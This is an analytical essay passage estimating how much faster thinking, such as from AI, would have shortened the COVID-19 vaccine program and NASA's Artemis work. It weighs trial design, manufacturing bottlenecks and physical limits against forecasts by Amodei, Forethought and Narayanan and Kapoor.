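In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus. They do not have to wait for chance infections, so 100 to 200 volunteers might have been enough to test a COVID-19 vaccine in weeks. About 38,000 people signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigned for such trials.

The preparations take much longer than the trial. Researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes mild illness, starting with tiny amounts and increasing them with each new group of volunteers. They also need secure wards and an ethics board's approval. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) says this typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, though eight might be possible.

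AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have saved about two months, assuming preparations were complete by July 2020. That deadline was about six and a half months after the sequence appeared, but AI Impacts' own minimum for preparation is eight months. If researchers had started on 11 January, prepared for eight months and run the trial for two, they would have had results in mid-November, about when the ordinary trials did.

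Researchers could have exposed volunteers to infected people instead of a virus prepared in a laboratory. AI Impacts suggests this might have shown which vaccines worked by May 2020, but calls the estimate very speculative. Więcek and colleagues give a more cautious date, September. Nobody had received Moderna's vaccine before 16 March, so the volunteers would have faced an untested vaccine and a poorly understood disease at the same time.

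Another problem was that researchers would have wanted young, healthy volunteers for a challenge trial, but the disease was most dangerous to older people, whose immune systems often respond less well to vaccines. A challenge trial could have helped by showing which immune responses protect people. Researchers could then have looked for the same responses in older volunteers, but they would still have had to recruit and test those volunteers.

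Regulators had no clear procedure for authorizing a vaccine on such evidence and showed little willingness to do so. They would also have wanted safety data from thousands more people. Britain eventually ran a COVID-19 challenge study, mainly to find a suitable dose of the virus. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* notes that the study had no serious adverse events. But it had at most 90 volunteers, and the absence of such events in 90 people cannot rule out a 3% risk.

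### Four trial designs compared

*A Cost/Benefit Analysis of Clinical Trial Designs for COVID-19 Vaccine Candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated four kinds of trial, each starting on 1 August 2020, under 504 combinations of assumptions. The results below are for a vaccine that prevents half of infections.

| Design | How it works | Days until approval |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 30,000 people, each observed for 180 days | 476 |
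| Optimized | The same, but with the observation period shortened to suit the epidemic | 326–380 |
| Adaptive | Up to six early checks, 30 days apart | 246–306 |
| Challenge | 250 volunteers, plus a later safety study of 5,000 | 221–311 |

If a challenge trial took 30 days to set up, it finished about a month before the adaptive trial. In a scenario where people became more careful as deaths rose, finishing earlier prevented about 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths in the United States. If setup took 90 days, the challenge trial finished about a month after the adaptive trial, and a similar number of additional people died. Challenge trials did better when the virus spread slowly, because ordinary trials then had to wait longer for cases.

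The real trials were faster than all of these estimates. Moderna went from the start of phase 3 to authorization in 144 days, partly because the vaccine was much more effective than expected and infections surged. Berry and colleagues had also allowed 120 days for writing up and reviewing the results, but Moderna and the FDA needed only 27 days after the data cutoff for the main efficacy analysis.

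Faster paperwork would have helped the simulated challenge trial much less. Setting up and running the trial takes 101 of the 221 days, and paperwork and review take the other 120. The 106-day safety study runs alongside the paperwork. If the paperwork took 27 days, approval would still have to wait for the safety study, and the total would fall only to 207 days. Starting the safety study earlier, as in Więcek's proposal, would save more time.

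### What a month was worth

Więcek and colleagues estimated how many deaths earlier vaccination would have prevented. They fitted a model of the epidemic to British and American data, then simulated starting vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. They repeated this with 100 sets of assumptions about how well the vaccines worked and how long protection lasted.

Starting 30 days earlier would have prevented an average of 53,000 American and 10,000 British deaths by 1 July 2021. Starting 90 days earlier would have prevented 130,000 and 48,000. These estimates include no extra vaccine production in 2020, and supply limited the American gain only in the 90-day case.

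The gains were less certain over a longer period. People vaccinated earlier lost their protection earlier, so some simulations had more deaths the following winter. By 1 January 2022, the average number of American lives saved by a 90-day head start had fallen to 65,000. The model also left out the harm from authorizing a less safe vaccine. All five researchers worked with 1Day Sooner, which had an interest in showing that speed mattered, but even their lowest estimates suggest that starting a few weeks earlier would have saved thousands of lives.

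### The tally from sequence to authorization

This table follows Moderna's vaccine and counts in days. The ranges are rough estimates, made in the same way as for the earlier programs.

| Stretch | Days | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine, 11–13 January | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Making and checking the first batch, to 24 February | 42 | 0–4 | 0 | 38–42 |
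| Preparing phase 1, to 16 March | 21 | 0–7 | 0–10 | 4–21 |
| Getting the first phase 1 results, to 18 May | 63 | 0–14 | 0 | 49–63 |
| Preparing phase 3, to 27 July | 70 | 10–50 | 0–20 | 0–60 |
| Running phase 3, to 21 November | 117 | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Finishing the analysis and applying, to 30 November | 9 | 7–9 | 0 | 0–2 |
| FDA review, to 18 December | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 342 | 19–86 | 18–48 | 208–305 |

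Thinking ten times faster would have saved 17 to 77 days, or 5% to 23% of the total time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten weeks before phase 3, because no public record shows whether the trial plan, the clinics or the supply of doses delayed its start.

The upper figure is probably too high. If phase 3 had started in June, it would have had to collect its cases before the autumn surge, so the results would not have arrived earlier by the same number of days. The safety follow-up would have taken just as long.

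Counting from the announcement of Operation Warp Speed on 15 May gives 217 days, and the speed of thinking limited progress on roughly 17 to 62 of them. Thinking ten times faster would then have saved 15 to 56 days, or 7% to 26% of the total, even though this count excludes the vaccine's design.

Better organization might have saved a similar amount of time. CEPI (2022), an international foundation that funds vaccine research, estimated that developers could have reached authorization in about 250 to 300 days by combining the best practices already in use. That estimate assumes that developers have experience with a related virus and still run a phase 3 trial. Meeting CEPI's target of 100 days would require changing how developers test vaccines.

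## Making and delivering the vaccine doses, 2020–2021

When the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, the company's first shipment held 2.9 million doses. The United States had about 265 million adults, and each would need two doses. Pink Sheet's *The Absurd COVID-19 Vaccine Regulatory Race* argued that the key date was the day supplies became large enough for an effective vaccination campaign, rather than the day of authorization.

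### If authorization had come earlier

Pfizer first tried to make the vaccine on an industrial scale on 11 September 2020, at its plant near Kalamazoo, Michigan. The Washington Post's *Inside Pfizer's race to produce the world's biggest supply of COVID vaccine* reports that operators found most of the lipids, the fats that encase the mRNA, missing from the tank at the end of the run. Engineers traced the loss to a failed filter membrane, and Pfizer's Belgian plant completed a successful run three days after the Kalamazoo run.

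At first Pfizer needed about 110 days to make and test a batch. A batch started on 27 July, when the company's phase 3 trial began, would have been ready around 14 November. To have doses in September, Pfizer would have had to start in May or early June, before it had chosen one of its four vaccine candidates. Moderna was no further ahead, because it owned only a plant for trial-sized batches and signed a contract for large-scale production on 1 May.

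An authorization in September would therefore have released very few doses. One in mid-November might have released a few million, which could have done a lot of good in nursing homes. Cases peaked in mid-January 2021, just as the first vaccinations were starting to work, according to *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*.

In simulations by Więcek and colleagues, supply limited the gain from starting vaccination 90 days earlier. Pfizer's record suggests that supply would also have limited the gain from starting 60 days earlier, in mid-October. The companies might have built their production lines sooner if they had expected an earlier authorization, but they were already building as fast as they could get equipment.

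### From DNA to a frozen vial

Pfizer made its American doses in three states. In Missouri, bacteria copied small rings of DNA that carried the gene for the spike protein. In Massachusetts, enzymes used this DNA as a template to make mRNA. In Michigan, pumps drove the mRNA and lipids together at high pressure to form tiny particles. Workers filtered the product, then had 46 hours to put it in vials and freeze it before it could spoil.

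Nobody had mixed mRNA and lipids on this scale. BioNTech's mixer was small enough to fit on a table, and Pfizer's engineers decided they had no time to design, build and test a large one. They instead ordered many small mixers, each about the size of a stack of silver dollars, and ran them in eight parallel systems. The Manhattan Project had saved design time the same way with its S-50 plant.

In *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, Bown and Bollyky (2021) traced six vaccines to nearly 100 facilities. They report that companies ran short of lipids, filters, pumps, skilled workers and the disposable bags that line the reactors. Factories that could fill sterile vials were scarce too. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

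In December Pfizer decided to make the scarcest lipid itself. A team of 40 started on 15 December and took a little over a month to design the equipment, assemble it and review its safety. It finished its first batch nine weeks after Pfizer chose the site, according to Pfizer's *Shot of a Lifetime*. Faster thinkers could have shortened the design work, but starting in the summer would have saved far more time.

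### Paying before the results

Operation Warp Speed's main method was to pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Manufacturers usually expand production only after a regulator approves a vaccine. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), between March and November 2020 the government awarded $12.8 billion for developing vaccines and for an initial 600 million doses from six companies. It paid most of the companies as they reached milestones, whether or not the FDA authorized their vaccines. Pfizer took no money in advance, and the government agreed to pay it $19.50 a dose on delivery if the FDA authorized its vaccine.

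Comparing Moderna's two main production sites suggests how much the early money helped. Its contractor, Lonza, built lines in New Hampshire with American support and began large-scale production there in 2020. Lonza's three new lines in Switzerland, which apparently had no such subsidy, were not yet producing vaccine in early January 2021.

This was another case of concurrency, and it had the usual cost. By late March 2021, three of the six companies, whose first production awards totaled $4.6 billion, still had no American authorization. But Więcek cites an estimate in Asterisk that the whole program would have paid for itself if it shortened the pandemic by only 12 hours.

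The government also helped with supplies and factories. Army engineers oversaw construction, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and 16 military staff checked quality at two factories. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could give a company's orders priority over those of other customers. Five of the six companies had this priority early on, but Pfizer did not get it until 22 December. Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, said that Pfizer had been ending up last in line.

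Priority ratings shifted the filter shortage to other buyers because they could not increase the supply. By March, officials were warning that the ratings had begun to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

### The shortfall at the end of 2020

In May 2020 Slaoui said he was confident of having "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. A manufacturing consultant later called this a fantasy. The contracts were for fewer, a total of 55 million doses by the end of December, 40 million of them from Pfizer, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall*. Pfizer then changed its estimates repeatedly.

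| Date | Pfizer doses for the United States by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| July contract | 40 million |
| Late summer | 50 million |
| Mid-November | Fewer than 40 million |
| First week of December | 22 million |
| Later in December | 18 million |
| Actually released | 16 million |

Pfizer says it told officials about the lower figures earlier in the autumn. Several of those officials remember hearing of them only in December.

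Pfizer's explanations for halving its worldwide 2020 target, from 100 million doses to 50 million, were not quite consistent. It told The Washington Post that the cause was late trial results, not manufacturing or raw materials, but it told NPR that raw-material supplies had taken longer than expected to build up. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because the first industrial run had failed in September and Pfizer was so short of filters that it found a way to reuse them.

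Pfizer's missing 24 million doses amounted to about three weeks of American supply at the average rate of the following weeks. Faster thinking would have recovered little of that time, because the engineers needed at most three days to understand the failed run but months to get enough filters and lipids.

### From 110 days to 60

In February 2021 Pfizer said it would soon cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to an average of 60. Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer to nearly halve COVID-19 vaccine production timeline, sterile injectables VP says* reports that making the DNA would soon take nine or ten days instead of 16. That accounts for six or seven of the 50 days saved.

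The rest of the time saved is harder to attribute to one cause. FDAnews' *Pfizer to Halve Production Time for its COVID-19 Vaccine* credits new production lines at all three plants and methods the company had learned, including the faster DNA step. The extra lines probably reduced the time that material waited between steps. Better planning could have done the same by having tests and equipment ready when a batch arrived, but the company's figures do not separate the two effects.

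A shorter batch time increases output only if the equipment can process more material per day. Output per day equals the number of doses in progress divided by the days each batch takes, so going from 110 days to 60 would raise output by 83% if the amount in progress stayed the same. If the filters are already at capacity, however, output stays the same and less material waits to be filtered. Pfizer removed that limit by adding filter area and replacing 140-liter vats with 280-liter ones, which raised a batch from 1.7 million doses to more than 3 million.

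Manufacturers also needed time to gain experience, since they were learning as they went. "Nobody's ever produced mRNA vaccines at this scale," the production consultant Robert Van Exan said in a report carried by MalaysiaNow (2021). A batch took 110 days, so one begun in late August was not finished until mid-December. Faster thinkers could have drawn the lessons from that batch in hours, but only after the plants had finished making it.

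### From too few doses to too few takers

The table shows how many doses had passed their quality checks by each date. The February figure is an estimate from the weekly averages, and the May figure is what the companies were expected to supply.

| Date | Total doses released in the US |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | 16 million from Pfizer, plus Moderna's |
| 31 January 2021 | 63.7 million |
| About 21 February | 80–90 million |
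| 29 March | 226 million |
| 31 May | 487 million (expected) |

Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from then until the end of March. At the March rate, the total would have passed Operation Warp Speed's goal of 300 million around 20 April.

For part of January, delivery limited vaccination more than production did. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021) reported that states had not used nearly two thirds of the doses they had received. Health departments told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when, which made it hard to plan clinics. The government had made $340 million available to help them prepare, but scheduled $140 million of it for 15 December, the day after vaccination began. Faster planning and earlier funding would have helped.

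Clinics then caught up with deliveries. By 27 March, providers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses the government had distributed, or 82%. In February officials still expected demand to exceed supply, according to KFF Health News, so production was probably the main limit again by then.

Every adult became eligible on 19 April. At some point between then and early June, people's willingness to be vaccinated probably replaced supply as the main limit. By 25 August, 73% of adults, or about 193 million people, had received at least one dose. Two doses for each of them would come to 387 million, and that many would have reached the states by early June even if deliveries had stayed at March's rate.

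*Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* projects that about 77,000 more Americans would have died by the end of June 2021 if the country had vaccinated people at half the actual daily rate.

### Making the same doses go further

Governments could also have protected more people with the same vaccine supply. In early 2021 Britain lengthened the gap between the first and second doses from three or four weeks to 12, so that more people could get a first dose quickly. Więcek cites a model in which this reduced British COVID-19 deaths in 2021 by about 15%.

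The United States kept the shorter gap between doses and, in January, was holding half its supply in reserve. A country that receives 8 million doses a week for 12 weeks can give first doses to 48 million people if it sets aside a second dose for each of them, or to 96 million if it gives only first doses until week 12. Giving only first doses at first would have helped the United States little in the weeks when states had unused doses, but much more in February and March.

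Smaller doses might have helped even more. Some trial data suggested that a lower dose of either mRNA vaccine would be only slightly less effective. If half a dose had been enough, supply would have doubled at once, with no new filters or factories. No country used smaller doses for first courses, though Moderna later used a smaller dose for boosters.

No full trial had tested these schedules, as opponents pointed out. One company told GAO that the emergency had left it no time to find the smallest effective dose. Companies also had little reason to pay for a trial of a slightly weaker version of their own product. The arithmetic took minutes, so faster thinking would not have changed the outcome. To change it, governments would have had to pay for the trials in 2020 or, like Britain, decide without them.

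### The tally from sequence to open eligibility

There were 464 days between 11 January 2020 and 19 April 2021, 122 more than between the same starting date and the authorization of Moderna's vaccine. This count is based on production rather than the trials because an earlier authorization would not have supplied the doses. It uses Pfizer's dates because Pfizer made about 57% of the doses Americans had received by August 2021. The ranges are rough estimates, made using the same method as before.

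| Stretch | Days | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing candidates and agreeing on a partnership, to 17 March 2020 | 66 | 5–26 | 5–20 | 20–56 |
| Designing and building production lines, to 14 September | 181 | 20–90 | 0 | 91–161 |
| Making the first batches and raising output, to 22 February 2021 | 161 | 5–40 | 0–20 | 101–156 |
| Producing at the higher rate, to 19 April | 56 | 0 | 0–12 | 44–56 |
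| Total | 464 | 30–156 | 5–52 | 256–429 |

In the second row, design may account for up to half the time. In the third, the decision time covers the wait for a priority rating. In the last, it covers the 12 days gained when the president moved the eligibility date from 1 May to 19 April.

Thinking ten times faster would have saved 27 to 140 days on this path, or 6% to 30%. But people could not have received the extra doses before authorization, which would have come only 17 to 77 days sooner, a cut of 5% to 23%. If clinics had still needed four months to get from the first recipients to everyone, eligibility would also have opened to everyone 17 to 77 days sooner, a cut of 4% to 17%. A larger stock of doses might have shortened those four months somewhat, but the doses left unused in January suggest that clinics' capacity would soon have limited the pace.

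## Better design tools and AI, 2021–2026: whether programs have become faster

Engineers now have far better computers, simulations and design software than the staff of the Manhattan Project or Apollo did, and AI writes much of their code. If slow thinking had been the main obstacle in those programs, similar work should now take much less time. The most direct comparison is NASA's Artemis program, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon.

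### Artemis and Apollo

So far Artemis has been slower than Apollo. The money and staff figures in the table come from Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), and most of the Artemis dates come from *NASA* (2026), GAO's yearly review of NASA's largest projects.

| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| From the president setting the goal to the first landing | 8 years 2 months | At least 10 years (landing planned for 2028) |
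| From the Moon rocket's first flight to its first flight with a crew | 13 months | Almost 3.5 years |
| Cost up to the first landing, in 2025 dollars | $290 billion | $105 billion (projected) |
| Yearly spending, in 2025 dollars | $42 billion at its peak | $6 billion on average |
| NASA's own staff | Nearly 35,000 in 1964 | About 14,000 in 2026 |

The ten years are counted from a 2017 presidential directive, but the rocket dates back to a 2010 law. The landing may also be delayed. The next flight, Artemis III, will test docking with a lunar lander in Earth orbit. According to *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026), it was about three months behind schedule in September 2026, and NASA's best case was a launch in summer 2027.

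Money explains part of the difference. Apollo's budget grew tenfold in its first few years, so NASA could work on many hard problems at once, while Artemis received about the same amount each year regardless of its problems. The $105 billion figure is a little uncertain because the Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending* gives the same total for a longer period, from the start of work on the rocket and capsule to the first attempt to launch a crew. At $6 billion a year, the longer period fits the total better. Either way, Apollo cost nearly three times as much.

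Some of the other differences should have favored Artemis. NASA already had launch pads, test stands and a commercial space industry to draw on, and it knew that the Moon's surface would bear a lander's weight. But Artemis is also trying to do more than Apollo did. NASA wants a lasting base, and it requires both lander companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, to complete a Moon landing without a crew before carrying astronauts, which Apollo did not require of its lander.

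Politics also caused delays. In 2025 the president proposed canceling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress kept the agency's funding roughly level, but by then NASA was losing staff, including about 22% of its civil servants within a year. NASA also put off setting a budget and schedule for its new space suits until a new administrator could review them.

That administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the delay on institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and "endless deliberation" in a speech that Cowing (2026) reprinted in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*. He was defending his own overhaul of the program, so he had a reason to stress his predecessors' decisions. But he also said that Apollo's engineers had much less technology to help them, and he did not name a lack of design tools among the causes.

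### What Artemis has been waiting for

GAO describes a good deal of building and testing in the individual projects. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, must refuel from other Starships in orbit before it leaves for the Moon. By May 2026 SpaceX had not shown that it could store and transfer fuel in orbit, and it was more than a year behind schedule on its main design review, the fuel test and the uncrewed landing. Blue Origin's rocket exploded on its launch pad that month, and the company had to redesign and rebuild the pad.

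Design problems with the weight of NASA's second launch tower delayed the steel, and therefore the start of construction. Later, the contractor had most of the tower standing but had installed only 3% of the cables, partly because the cables it received had faults. NASA had expected the tower by early 2023. When NASA stopped work in February 2026, it expected delivery between March and July 2027.

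The design of the space suits depends partly on lander tests. Scientific American's *NASA’s 2028 moonshot may be delayed because of lack of space suits* quotes an expert who says that fitting the suits to the lander is one cause of delay, because the lander's design is not yet final. NASA will not choose between the two landers until tests show which is ready, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Suit designers who worked faster could prepare for both landers, but they would still have to wait for the tests to learn which one will fly.

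The comparison shows that a large improvement in design tools was not enough to make up for less money, fewer staff and more changes of plan. The tools may still have saved time, since Artemis might have been even slower without them. Artemis is also an unfavorable example, because most of NASA's major projects reported no new delays in the past year.

### Engines that still have to run

SpaceX has relied on frequent flights to find faults in Starship and its Raptor engine. In 2025 it lost three of the spacecraft in flight tests and a fourth on the ground, then made two successful flights in August and October. Fuel leaks destroyed the spacecraft lost in March. A new version of the engine, with welded fuel joints to prevent such leaks, first flew 14 months after that loss, in May 2026.

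That is less than half the 31 months Rocketdyne needed to cure the F-1's combustion instability. But a leaking joint is easier to understand than a pressure wave that nobody could predict, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much simulation helped. SpaceX's willingness to lose rockets let it learn quickly from each flight, but it still had to build the next one, and seven months passed between its October flight and the first flight of the new engine.

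The thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed during a flight with astronauts in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. GAO reports that NASA's investigation found management failures and gaps in knowledge caused by insufficient thruster testing. Better analysis might have exposed some of those gaps, but more test firings would have filled them.

For some tests, the waiting is the measurement. NASA is developing an electric thruster that must run for years in space, and planned to run one for 23,000 hours to see how it wears. The thruster can run only about 70% of the time because the vacuum chamber needs maintenance, so the test would take

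23,000 / 0.7 ≈ 32,900 hours,

or about three and three quarter years. Ten chambers with ten thrusters would give more reliable results, but no sooner.

NASA shortened the test by reassigning the thrusters from a planned space station near the Moon to a Mars mission on which they would not have to run as long. This brought the expected end of testing back within the schedule. The reassignment resulted from a policy change made for other reasons.

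### The 100-day vaccine

In 2021 the G7 governments adopted CEPI's target of having a vaccine ready for its first authorization within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic virus.

| Part of the work | Days in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch | 42 |
| Preparing and running the trials | 271 |
| Final analysis, application and review | 27 |
| Total | 342 |

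If everything except the trials took as long as it did in 2020, a 100-day program would have 29 days left for testing in people. That is just enough time to give both of Moderna's injections, which were 28 days apart. Designing the vaccine instantly would save only two more days, so the developer would have to do most of the testing before the outbreak.

CEPI aims to shorten testing by preparing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses. Once a prototype has been through trials, its developer knows which protein to use, what dose to give and which side effects to expect. When a related virus appears, the developer changes the sequence and tests the new version on far fewer people. The first authorization would rest mainly on immune responses, and researchers would measure protection against illness afterward. This would save far more time than any improvement in design, but regulators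 would have to accept weaker evidence that the vaccine prevents disease.

Manufacturing would also have to start earlier. Pfizer expected to cut the time for a batch from 110 days to 60, which is still more than half of the 100 days. To have many doses on day 100, a manufacturer would need its factory, supplies and quality tests in place beforehand and would have to start production during the trial.

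Health workers in Uganda tested part of the plan in early 2025, when they began a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola four days after the government declared an outbreak. They could start so soon because the vaccine already existed and researchers had prepared for such a trial. The outbreak ended that April after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few for a trial that depends on people falling ill.

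Political support has been less steady. In August 2025 the US health department said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The 100-day target is still a plan, and it depends on governments paying for advance work when there is no emergency.

### Protein designs that mostly fail

AI has made its most obvious gains in biological design, the step that took Moderna two days. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose AI models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each of the five targets had some proteins that appeared to bind to it in the laboratory. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News (November 2026).

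Suppose each design has an independent chance p of binding. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, a laboratory must test n designs, where

1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95.

Raising the success rate from 1% to 11% would cut the number of tests needed from 299 to 26, a reduction of more than 90%.

Testing 26 protein designs instead of 299 would save less than nine tenths of the time. Laboratories usually test many proteins side by side, often on 96-well plates, so 26 designs fit on one plate and 299 on four. If a laboratory can run four plates at once, it can make and measure either set in one round. Better designs save a lot of money and some labor, but they save time mainly when they remove whole rounds.

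Binding is also only an early step toward a drug, because a protein that binds its target may still be toxic, break down too quickly or do nothing useful in the body. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. OpenAI wrote in an account of earlier protein research with the company Retro Biosciences that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

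### AI companies as a test case

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt (October 2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Faster thinking should help AI development more than almost any other kind of engineering, because researchers write code, run it on computers they already have and read the results, without testing on patients or building rockets.

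Writing code may not have been on the critical path. If researchers have to wait for computers to train a model, they gain little from finishing the code a day earlier. DeepMind attributed the one model that beat the trend to more computing power and more investment by the organization.

The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI may have become more useful in between, or its help may have kept progress steady while the problems got harder. Frequent releases are weak evidence, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu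 had products to promote, so the October measurement deserves more weight for the period it covers.

AI needs computing power, which depends on factories and construction. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. The agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth, Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported, and that the grids in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia could not support all the projects planned there. Oak Ridge had similar trouble with generators and copper. The current shortages slow construction but don't stop it, and a doubling in about five years would still be very fast for such a large industry.

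### Three views of the physical limits

Few people who expect AI to speed up science deny that experiments take time. They disagree about how long that will matter.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data and rules made by people. He expects these to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

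Amodei uses the COVID-19 vaccines to argue that clinical trials go faster when a product works very well. He writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. The nine months match the time from Moderna's first injection, in March 2020, to the first US authorization. Two months after that injection was mid-May, when Moderna had neutralizing-antibody results from eight people. If the two months are counted from the publication of the virus's sequence instead, they end before anyone had received the vaccine.

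But his larger forecast doesn't depend on the two-month figure. He thinks progress could be very rapid even if each drug took a year from start to finish, as long as many projects ran at once and each needed only a few attempts. If each treatment needs three one-year attempts, researchers working in parallel could finish a thousand treatments in the same three years as one. The world could therefore make enormous progress in a decade without finishing any single project much faster. The record of the crash programs is only weak evidence against him because it concerns how long one project takes.

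In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought consider a century of technological progress compressed into a decade. At that rate, the Manhattan Project would have taken less than four months instead of three years. Thinking ten times faster would have cut the time to the first explosion by at most 29%, so builders would also have had to put up Oak Ridge and Hanford about ten times faster.

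Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, addresses that gap. It describes AI first directing human workers, then running factories where robots build more robots, and later manufacturing with very small machines. The second stage, they argue, could start with robot factories that double in number about once a year. This would change the speed of physical production, which the estimates for the crash programs hold fixed. But at one doubling a year, a tenfold increase takes more than three years, longer than the construction of Oak Ridge. The gain would therefore depend heavily on how many robots exist at the start.

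The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the most cautious view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products as separate stages, and expect adoption to take decades because organizations and laws change slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganize their buildings and work. They also point out that in dangerous settings a machine cannot learn quickly by making mistakes.

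Operation Warp Speed partly supports the view that institutions are slow to adopt new technology, since clinics were not ready for all the doses they received in January 2021. But the FDA reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days. Institutions moved much faster than usual when many people were dying, so the pace of ordinary adoption is a poor guide to how fast a government would move in a crash program.

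### Other routes, fewer tests and more work in parallel

The best reply to anyone who stresses physical limits is that faster thinkers would have time to look for a better approach, learn more from each test and run more of the work in parallel, rather than follow the same schedule faster.

Better development plans have saved a lot of time. Flying the Saturn V with all its stages live saved Apollo up to 22 months, more than most estimates of the time faster thinking would save. NASA made a similar choice in February 2026, when it dropped an upgraded upper stage and the new launch tower that went with it. GAO reports that the tower could not have supported a landing mission before 2029 without special measures. By adapting an existing stage instead, NASA kept a landing in 2028 possible, which might save a year if the new plan holds.

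A good idea shortens a program only after someone in charge adopts it. To make that change, NASA needed someone with the authority to cancel a contract that had grown from $383 million to more than $1.1 billion. A faster mind might have proposed the change earlier, but the tower had been in trouble for years, and NASA did not need a difficult calculation to see that an existing stage might do. NASA OIG (2026), the agency's inspector general, found that the contract for the canceled upper stage did not list a date for accepting the finished hardware. George Mueller's decision on the Saturn V also depended on his authority to overrule engineers who preferred the older method.

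Engineers can run fewer tests when each one yields more information. By setting off small bombs inside the F-1 engine, they learned in one firing what might otherwise have taken hundreds. AI could find more methods like this, and it can discard bad designs before anyone builds them. For example, raising the share of designed proteins that work from 1% to 11% would mean making fewer that fail. But it is hard to know when a prediction is good enough to replace a test. The theorists at Los Alamos were wrong about the force of the Trinity explosion by almost a factor of four, and they could not have known this without setting off the bomb.

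Running more work in parallel is the weakest part of the reply, because crash programs already do it. Doing more of it costs money and risks rework. Axiom, which makes the Artemis space suits, plans to assemble suits for flight before it has fully tested the first ones, and GAO warns that a fault found in testing could force the company to take the flight suits apart. Faster thinkers could choose more carefully which steps to overlap, but they would still need a second set of parts, workers to build it and someone willing to pay for the copies that fail.
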